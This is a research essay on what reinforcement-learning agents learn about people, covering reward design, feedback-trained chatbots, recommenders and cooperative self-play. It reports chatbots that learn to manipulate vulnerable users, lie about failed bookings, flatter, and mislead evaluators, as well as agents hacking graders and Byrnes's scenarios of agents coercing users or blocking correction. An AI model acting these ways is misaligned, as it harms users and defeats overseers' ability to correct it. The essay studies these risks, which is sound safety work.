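In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes goes through the essay's rewards and asks how a very capable agent might get a high score in ways nobody wanted. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise under threat of death, or drug the user to sleep. It could also attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could bribe or threaten the examiner.

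Most of these strategies require the agent to know something about people. An agent with no model of people could still find the paint shaker, because the shaker gives it another way to earn reward that doesn't depend on the user's legs.

He also considers the two-level scheme, picturing a user who sets the coefficients on a hundred signals by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. He argues that if every combination leads a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Making human feedback the single overall reward brings back his worry about forced feedback.

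The snake-pit argument seems too quick for agents of moderate ability. A combination of rewards can be safer than its parts, because a user whose tracker is on a paint shaker will presumably complain. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently correct such behaviour by switching an agent off and changing its reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, because the agent will then try to prevent the complaint too. His argument depends on agents becoming able to deceive or coerce the people who give the feedback. He grants that a short-term goal, such as better fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that these failures will return because engineers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language.

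Byrnes also doubts that learning about people would make an agent care about them. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns what the stranger wants and what happens to people who queue, but this doesn't make the observer want the stranger to get ice cream. Hunters can likewise predict what animals want without caring about them. Byrnes thinks current language models are different because pretraining turns observations of human behaviour directly into similar behaviour, so they inherit some human kindness. An agent trained from its own experience would have only its reward to make it kind. If he is right, the health assistant might notice a person's distress but would respond considerately only as far as its reward had trained it to.

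Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

In the comments, Byrnes describes a reward that he thinks would work for a while, in which a person presses a button only once they are sure they won't regret it. If the AI's job is to earn a billion dollars, the person can check the bank account and wait. He thinks the reward would fail for AI safety research, because people would sometimes press the button for a convincing argument that was wrong. It would also fail for any job once the AI could seize the button. The reward depends on a person both for earning money and for safety research, but for earning money that person only has to read a bank balance.

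### Does the task matter more than the feedback?

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah proposed scoring how much an AI models people on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that the score depends mainly on the AI's task and much less on where its feedback comes from. An AI trained by people to do physics would still learn little about them, while an AI that sells things would learn a lot about people even if its reward were simply the money from sales.

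The two men also distinguished feedback on results, such as whether a transistor works, from feedback on process, such as how the AI designed it. Feedback on process reveals more about the people who give it. Shah guessed that it might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he said he had made up, but might add 1% for a sales or marketing AI.

These guesses are compatible with process feedback adding the same amount of information about people in both cases, say 9 units. A physics AI that had 1 unit would then have 10, and a marketing AI that had 900 would have 909. The task would explain most of the difference between the totals, as Shah claimed. But the 9 units would be about the AI's supervisors, while the marketing AI's other 900 would be about its customers. Garrabrant similarly said that process feedback might hardly change the amount of human information in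 a marketing AI and still bring it closer to manipulation. The source of the feedback may matter more than the total amount of human information for the risk of an AI fooling its inspectors.

It is unclear how far an AI can get by learning from results alone. Shah said that AI could almost certainly do superhuman science without learning from people in some cases, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general this way, because learning to reason from people seems so much easier.

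### Systems that train on their users

Companies have begun to train AI on how its users behave. The reward could be a reaction, a prediction of a reaction or something else, so it matters exactly what each system optimises.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta around the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. The researchers chose this "Love" reaction partly because it correlated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same rise in thumbs-up reactions. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

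Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so Han and colleagues trained a separate network to predict hearts from a million examples. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart, which serves as the reward. During training, the chatbot writes four replies to a prompt, the network scores them, and the chatbot learns to write more like the highest-scoring one. Two other networks, trained on the judgements of paid experts, score helpfulness and safety on other sets of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

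The engineers therefore built an explicit model of human behaviour and used it to produce the reward. It predicted well, at least for large groups. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. It also learned that users rarely give hearts to refusals, so it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

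While the chatbot trains, its reward comes from a fixed prediction of how users react, not from live users. It can therefore learn what pleases people but gains nothing from gradually changing what they like. Repeating the process with fresh reactions would make the reward depend on real users again. In live tests, the version that gave hearts the larger weight in training received 28% more of them than a version trained without hearts.

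A heart reaction to a message is hard to place in Silver and Sutton's scheme because it can be both a consequence of the message and a prejudgement of its advice. "Likes" are on their list, and a heart does measure how the message affected its reader. But if the message recommends an exercise programme, the user sends the heart before doing any exercise.

Echo, a framework tested on a tool that suggests code to programmers, has no numerical reward. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the tool on records of developers at work at Tencent Cloud. When the tool suggests code at the cursor, the system saves the text just before and after that point. It then tracks what the developer writes between those two pieces of text, until the developer changes either piece or moves to another file. Whatever is left in the gap becomes the correct answer, which another language model cuts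 down to the piece the developer needed at that moment.

If C₀ is the code when the tool made its suggestion and C_N is the code that the developer finally left, training reduces the average of

dist(Agent(C₀), C_N)

which is the distance between what the tool produces and what the developer kept. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but acceptance was how Dong and colleagues measured success and not what they trained on.

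Dong and colleagues present this as learning from experience and cite Silver and Sutton. The data do come from the tool's own use, but the method is closer to imitation, because the tool learns to write what a person would have left. This is behaviour prediction, though not necessarily of particular people. The researchers report that the improvement carried over to users outside the company, which suggests that the tool learned more than its own developers' habits.

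Echo also complicates Shah's claim. A code-completion tool could instead earn reward whenever the program passes its tests, and it would then have less reason to learn which of two working solutions a developer prefers. The feedback changes what the tool has to learn about people, although the task looks the same. Shah could reply that the tasks are different, since one tool has to write code that works and the other code that its user will keep. In that case, designers can't choose a task first and then look for a reward, because the reward partly determines the task.

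## What do agents learn about people when trained on their reactions?

Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people gives it an incentive to predict what will please them. But a crude rule might be enough, such as that praise gets better ratings than criticism, so we can't infer from the incentive alone how much the chatbot will learn about people. Most studies of this use pretrained language models, so it is unclear whether the models learned something new about people from the reward or only learned to use what they had already learned from text.

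### Chatbots that single out the users they can influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama that had already been safety-trained, on the reactions of simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with fresh conversations.

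In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. Some, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The chatbot could recognise them from a short note about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

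The notes mattered because the chatbot needed strong evidence that a user was gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains as many points with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the chatbot's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Only 2% of users are gameable, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest.

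The chatbot can also learn whom to exploit from a clue unrelated to character. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes for the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit only the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

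This is behaviour prediction, because the chatbot acts on a difference in how two kinds of people will react. The colour experiment also shows unusually clearly what the chatbot learned during reward training. Nothing in human writing links liking red with enjoying encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot must have learned that link from the reward. Pretraining had presumably already taught it how to encourage a gambler.

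It is less clear that the chatbot learned anything about what users believe. In another setting, its tool for booking tickets always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. None of the users could see the error message, so the chatbot needed only to learn that reporting success gets better ratings, without keeping track of what users knew. A better test would show the error to half the users and check whether the chatbot lied only to the other half.

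Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into the training data, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up three-quarters of the total. They also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task it removed only the obvious ways to avoid a bad rating. The chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

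Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users could be gamed, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

No real people took part in these experiments. A model played the gameable users, and Williams and colleagues had told it how to react, so the results show that a chatbot can find such a weakness but not how many people have it. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

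### Writing for an audience

Later work put language models in competition for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters, each of whom read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other method also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts, by adding this penalty to the training objective:

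−λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here a is the product, candidate or news story, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, tᵢ is what character i wrote about them, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is small when the model assigns high probability to the characters' actual comments.

Training a model to predict people's thoughts comes close to training it in mental-state attribution, though predicting what someone will write about their thoughts is still behaviour prediction. This training gave surprisingly little advantage. In direct contests, models trained to predict thoughts beat models trained only on the winning messages by an average of 50.2% to 49.8% in sales, and by about 51.6% to 48.4% on social media. A model can apparently learn to write what people like without learning much about why they like it.

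Both methods usually increased misleading or harmful content, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the people preferred the trained model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to people. But this doesn't show that deception won them over, because the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Both the model and its simulated audience had already learned about shoppers from human text, so the training probably drew on that knowledge more than it added to it.

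### Does human approval teach a model to mislead?

A model can also learn to satisfy the people who check its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model to get high scores from a second network that has learned to predict human ratings. Wen and colleagues used it to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

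The training barely improved accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more wrong answers. For questions about stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%. A probe that almost perfectly detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead on its own.

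In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because they had found in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests. Many of the model's wrong programs then passed every test that the evaluators wrote, although it had never seen those tests. A program that handles simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. The model therefore needed at most an aggregate pattern in how people check code, which the researchers had built into the reward.

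The results on stories are open to a more serious objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length, which they estimate left about 87% of the questions impossible to answer. The network that supplied the reward was never given the stories, so it couldn't favour correct answers. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

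Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer language model and several smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain everything else Wen and colleagues observed.

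Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that popular training software often truncates text and that real evaluators with little time can't check long articles either. This is a reasonable defence of calculating the reward without the story, but a weaker defence of leaving the story out of the model's input, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

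Neither side has settled how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Carroll, who also helped lead the study of gameable users, and his co-authors accept that training on *users'* reactions has led to misleading behaviour in real products. They doubt only that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements.

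### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. ChatGPT's memory of its users also contributed in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

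Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its usual evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of those evaluations tested specifically for sycophancy. Users' reactions had therefore helped both to train the model and to approve it. A trial like this is unlikely to catch flattery, because people who enjoy it will rate the model highly during training and again in the trial.

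This evidence is valuable because it comes from a product in public use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from removing only the new reward. The model may have learned only that people in general like agreement. It could already flatter people before the update, and the reward encouraged it to do so more often.

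Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this can happen. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Imagine a chatbot that endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and suppose that this factor averages 2 for replies that agree and 1 for replies that correct the user. After training, the chatbot agrees with probability

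(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 33%.

If the original chatbot never agreed with mistakes, the result would be zero, because in this idealised case training makes existing behaviour more common but can't create it. But developers can train a model repeatedly, so even rare behaviour can become common. If each round doubles the odds of a kind of reply that starts as one in a thousand, it will make up about half of all replies after ten rounds. Something similar may have happened to the chatbot that learned to encourage gamblers, which almost always behaved well before training but became harmful within a few rounds.

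Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by collecting 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each of many questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward networks gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

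Many of these users stated the wrong answer outright, so a model could agree with them by repeating it, without working out what they believed (mental-state attribution). Pretraining gives a model everything it needs to do this. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, an agent that learns from its own users would be more at risk of sycophancy than one that learns from independent raters.

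Meta's experiment with heart reactions produced a cruder behavior than agreement. Han and colleagues report that users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, and that when training put too much weight on predicted hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This too is an aggregate pattern. The phrase is common in human messages, but the chatbot learned through training that using it increased its reward.

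OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people enjoy an answer but later regret it. But a system that learns from long-term satisfaction can also earn more reward by changing what satisfies people, a concern researchers first studied in recommender systems.

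### Recommender systems and changing preferences

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, have learned from human reactions for much longer than chatbots have. Many learned from records of clicks and viewing, with little or no human-written text, so they are the clearest evidence that a system can learn a model of people from reactions alone. That model usually predicts a particular user's behaviour, such as what they will click on or watch next.

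The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender in live use. Its developers compared training on users' actual reactions with training on a network's predictions of those reactions. Training on actual reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, and training on predicted ones raised it by 0.54%. The developers also prefer actual reactions because a recommender can exploit a predictor's mistakes. Training on actual reactions avoids that problem, but the recommender could still exploit users' own weaknesses. The extra watch time might mean that people found better videos, or that they had come to want more of whatever the system showed them.

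Changing people's preferences can pay off if the system looks far enough ahead. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of varied videos. They click on only 20% of angry political videos at first, but after ten days of these they develop a taste for them and click on 50%. With one video a day, varied videos earn 9 clicks in thirty days on average, while political videos earn

10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12.

A system that counts only today's click will show varied videos, and one that plans for the month will show political ones. The second system can do this using only an aggregate pattern, such as that people click on more political videos after ten days, without representing the user's opinions.

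Williams and colleagues cite two studies in which simulated recommenders learned to influence their users. In one, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the system used its early recommendations to polarise users, which made their later clicks easier to get. In the other, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change, and used its predictions to penalise recommenders that shifted them too far. This remedy requires more knowledge of people than many recommenders have, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by keeping such knowledge out of it. In both studies, the simulated users changed their preferences because the researchers had programmed them to.

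Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from their usual feeds to chronological ones. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that changing how much hostile political content people saw on X for ten days shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

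These experiments suggest that a feed can change people a little, at least over short periods. They don't show that any recommender has learned to change people because this increases clicks. To show that, researchers would need to compare a system trained on immediate clicks with one trained on long-term engagement, and measure how each affects its users' preferences over months. A company could run this experiment on its own platform much more easily than outside researchers.

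### Is a model of a grader a model of people?

Many agents now get their rewards from automated graders, such as software tests or another AI model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed to act mainly to understand how its scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. People wrote that scorer, so an agent that understands it might seem to have learned about them too.

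What agents learn about people depends on what the grader measures. An agent that could predict every verdict of a proof checker would know a lot about logic and hardly anything about mathematicians. Meta's heart predictor, by contrast, was trained on human ratings and closely tracked how often real users gave hearts, so an agent that could predict its scores would know roughly what those users liked on average. According to Shapira and colleagues, a reward that is supposed to check correctness directly but favours wrong answers is badly specified, whereas a reward learned from human preferences that does the same may accurately reflect what the raters prefer.

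Software tests written by hand are harder to classify. Suppose a programmer forgets to test what happens when a list is empty, and an agent learns that it can return nonsense for empty lists. The agent has learned something about the tests, but it has learned something about the programmer only if it can also predict what they will forget to test next time.

Researchers could test for this by training an agent on many graders written by one programmer, then giving it two new graders, one written by the same programmer and one by a stranger. If the agent finds gaps equally often in both, it has probably learned about tests in general, or about oversights that most programmers share. If it finds gaps more often in the familiar programmer's grader, it has learned to predict a particular person. To check that this knowledge came from reward and not from pretraining, they could give the programmer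 an arbitrary habit, such as never testing lists of exactly seven items. The habit would serve the same purpose as the favourite colour did for the gameable users.

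## Do agents model others merely because others are present?

The cleaner works in the same hospital corridor as the linen robot, but its reward doesn't depend on her ratings or approval. Other drivers share the road with a self-driving car in the same way. Most of the people an agent meets in the real world will be like this, so it matters whether sharing a space with them is enough to make the agent model them.

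### Part of the scenery

An agent can treat the others around it as part of the environment. The robot would then represent the cleaner as one more moving object, like a lift door. Alternatively, it can represent her separately, keeping a record of what she is like that it can use in another corridor and replace when a colleague takes over her shift.

Treating others as scenery is simpler, and it works as long as they keep behaving in the same way. It becomes unstable when they are learning too. Suppose two delivery robots from different companies meet head-on every day, and each can keep to the window side or the wall side. At first, each chooses the wall side 80% of the time, so they block each other in

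0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of their meetings. As far as robot A can tell, B is an obstacle that is usually near the wall. If only A learned from this, it would move to the window side and the blockages would fall to 20%. But B has learned the same thing about A and moves to the window side too, so now they block each other every time. What each robot learned was true until the other one acted on what it had learned.

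Reinforcement learning algorithms usually rely on the same action in the same situation always having the same chance of success. A second learner breaks this assumption because its behavior changes as it learns. An agent that represented the other robot as a learner might foresee the change, but there are simpler remedies. Researchers can stop the other robot from learning, so that its behavior stays fixed, or give the agent a memory, so that it responds to what the other robot has done lately instead of what it does on average.

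Many researchers instead use self-play, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero. In self-play for driving, the surrounding traffic improves as the learner does (*TerraZero*, 2026). But copies of an agent may behave very differently from people.

### Cooking with strangers

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players work together in a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version for two cooks in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it, and both get the same reward for each soup.

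The researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. For comparison, they recorded about sixteen games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half of this data to imitate human play. They then put this network in the environment as a partner and trained another agent to earn as much reward as possible alongside it. Like the other agents, this one treated its partner as part of the environment, but its partner behaved somewhat like a human.

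Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation person scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant. The agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves, but they had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone walking round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other.

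Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation person behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent might have just learned to cope with a wider range of situations, and its partner's resemblance to a human might not have mattered. They thought this was unlikely, but two years later *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gave it considerable support.

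Strouse and colleagues used a method they call "fictitious co-play". They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent, which had a memory, to work with all 96 frozen copies. Some of these partners were experts with different habits, while others were beginners that moved at random. None of the new agent's training involved people.

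In the fictitious co-play experiment, 114 people each played twenty one-minute games with a variety of agents. They delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any of the main alternatives, including one trained with an imitation of a human player, and they also preferred it as a partner. However, the imitation was based on only a few human games in each kitchen, so a better imitation might have produced a stronger agent.

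The agent did much worse without incompetent partners in its training. In simulated games with a program that imitated a human player, the pair delivered 10.6 soups on average, but only 4.7 when the researchers had trained the agent with experts alone. The average also rose with the number of different training partners, from 8.4 soups with partners from four separately trained agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

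Training with varied partners that all seek the same reward still leaves out people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes many extra moves. The agents in the training population had all learned to make onion soup because it earned the most reward, and an agent trained with them spoiled the person's tomato soup. Adding more such partners wouldn't have helped, because none of them would have had a reason to pick up a tomato.

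### Driving among human drivers

The most impressive success without human data is in driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in a system called Gigaflow. The same policy controlled all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. To make them behave differently, the researchers varied the weight of each part of the reward, so that, for example, one driver might lose more reward than another for braking hard.

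Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, including recorded traffic scenes with human drivers, although it had never trained on human data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This is strong evidence that an agent can drive well among people without first learning from them. But drivers in a recording can't get used to the policy or take advantage of its caution, so these tests are weak evidence of how it would cope with people who do.

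Others have had less success with self-play. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a policy trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. Even after a hundred billion training steps, it did worse among cars that followed a standard rule for adjusting their speed to the traffic ahead. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with overcoming this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas but fell short of its performance, partly because its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, a failure similar to the one in the ring-shaped kitchen.

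A driving agent may not even need other learners around it. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among traffic that followed recordings or fixed rules, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. A car can apparently learn a great deal about driving from traffic that doesn't learn, although the recordings did contain human behaviour.

A policy that drives safely may still confuse people. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. It addresses this by rewarding the policy for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human driving, which puts human data back into the training.

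### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players usually need allies, because a unit can support another player's attack, but only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player version, six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent trained on human games, but one DORA did badly against six agents trained on human games. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked very well if most of the other players played the same way.

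To make an agent that could work with people, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, each player then tried to maximise

u − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is its expected score, π is its policy, τ is the imitation of human play and D measures how far apart the two are. A large λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue points. The agent, Diplodocus, assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ while it played with a small one itself. It therefore expected the others to be fairly human and chose strong moves in response.

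The researchers tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Altogether 62 people took part.

| Agent | How it used human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | stayed close to human play during self-play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a looser tie for some players | 26% |
| BRBot | trained against a fixed imitation of people | 23% |
| DORA | none | 13% |

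The scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average player gets about 14%. DORA was therefore an ordinary player in games with humans. The standard errors, 3 or 4 percentage points, are too large to separate the top three agents but small enough to show that DORA was well behind them.

Starting from human data wasn't enough either. Another agent began by imitating human players and then trained by unrestricted self-play. It got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and in games between programs it scored 15%, compared with 28% or 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Experience that doesn't include people may therefore gradually replace the model of people an agent starts with.

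### Why self-play works in some games and not others

In chess and other two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent doesn't have to know how its opponent will play. If the game is balanced, self-play can in principle find a strategy that at least draws on average against anyone. A human who plays differently from the copies the agent trained against is usually making mistakes, which help the agent.

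When players have to cooperate, a partner's mistake hurts them both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent picks the branch of a game that would earn 8 points if its partner also chose well, but the partner chooses badly and they get 1, the worst result available. Cooperation can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Two cooks can walk round a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise equally well, but they have to choose the same direction.

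The result therefore probably depends on how many such conventions a game allows and whether the training partners cover the ones people use. In a small kitchen, a few dozen partners seem to cover most of them. Road users can often avoid a misunderstanding by slowing down, so a wrong guess does less harm. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, and random variation between training partners is unlikely to produce the conventions of human players. Language is an even clearer case because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, agents left to invent a way to communicate would almost certainly not come up with English.

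### What agents remember about their partners

An agent that works well with strangers might have learned one policy that suits everyone, or it might work out what each partner is like. Strouse and colleagues' agent could have done either. Its 96 training partners were frozen, meaning they did not learn as it trained, so it could treat them as part of its environment. But it may still have gained from working out which partner it was paired with.

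*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of agents of this type. The game was again *Overcooked*, with artificial partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. In the tests, the slowest had to wait ten steps between actions. The agent was an ordinary neural network with a memory of 128 numbers, and its designers gave it no component for modelling others and no reward for doing so. It could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

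The agent learned to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners it hadn't met in training. The researchers trained probes to read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than chance, but they got more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one of opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory shifted to match the new partner.

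Another agent trained with the same variety of partners but had no power to assign jobs. Its memory contained much less information about them, less even than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner but could tell it what to do. In this experiment, the presence of others was not enough to produce much modelling. Agents learned most about their partners when they had to make decisions that depended on them, which fits the theoretical result that separate memories are necessary only where different hidden situations call for different actions.

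But the probes still found some information in the agent that couldn't assign jobs, so a lack of influence weakened the modelling but didn't eliminate it. A button that sets a colleague's task is also an unusual kind of influence. The linen robot can't tell the cleaner to mop somewhere else, but it can chime at her. A robot that learns when chiming works may have a similar reason to keep track of who she is.

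Another experiment used "blind" agents that couldn't see their partners, which ranged from competent to nearly random. The agents had to judge a partner from what happened to their own position and the items they were holding. These agents averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent with no memory. Removing cameras therefore may not prevent an agent from adapting to people, because what people do affects the agent's own work.

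These results all concern a partner's skill, which an agent could represent with just a record of how often the partner has acted. They are therefore evidence that agents predict behaviour, not that they attribute mental states. To test for representations of goals or beliefs, researchers would need partners that differed in what they wanted or had seen. For instance, half might prefer tomato soup, or might not know that someone had moved the plates.

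A successful probe also doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. Swapping partners doesn't prove this either, because a new partner changes what the agent observes as well as what it remembers. A better test would change only the memory. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test on an agent that pushes boxes around a puzzle. Researchers found where the agent represented its plans and altered them to make it follow a different route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer altered, compared with about a third or fewer when they used untrained probes. Changing where the agent pushed a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

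Those were the agent's own plans, not its knowledge of anyone else. Comparable evidence about partners still seems to be missing. As a first step, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting a new game with the agent's memory from an earlier one and seeing whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving it a memory of a different partner would be even more informative. If an agent remembered a fast server while working with a slow one, and kept telling the slow one to serve, it would clearly be using that memory.

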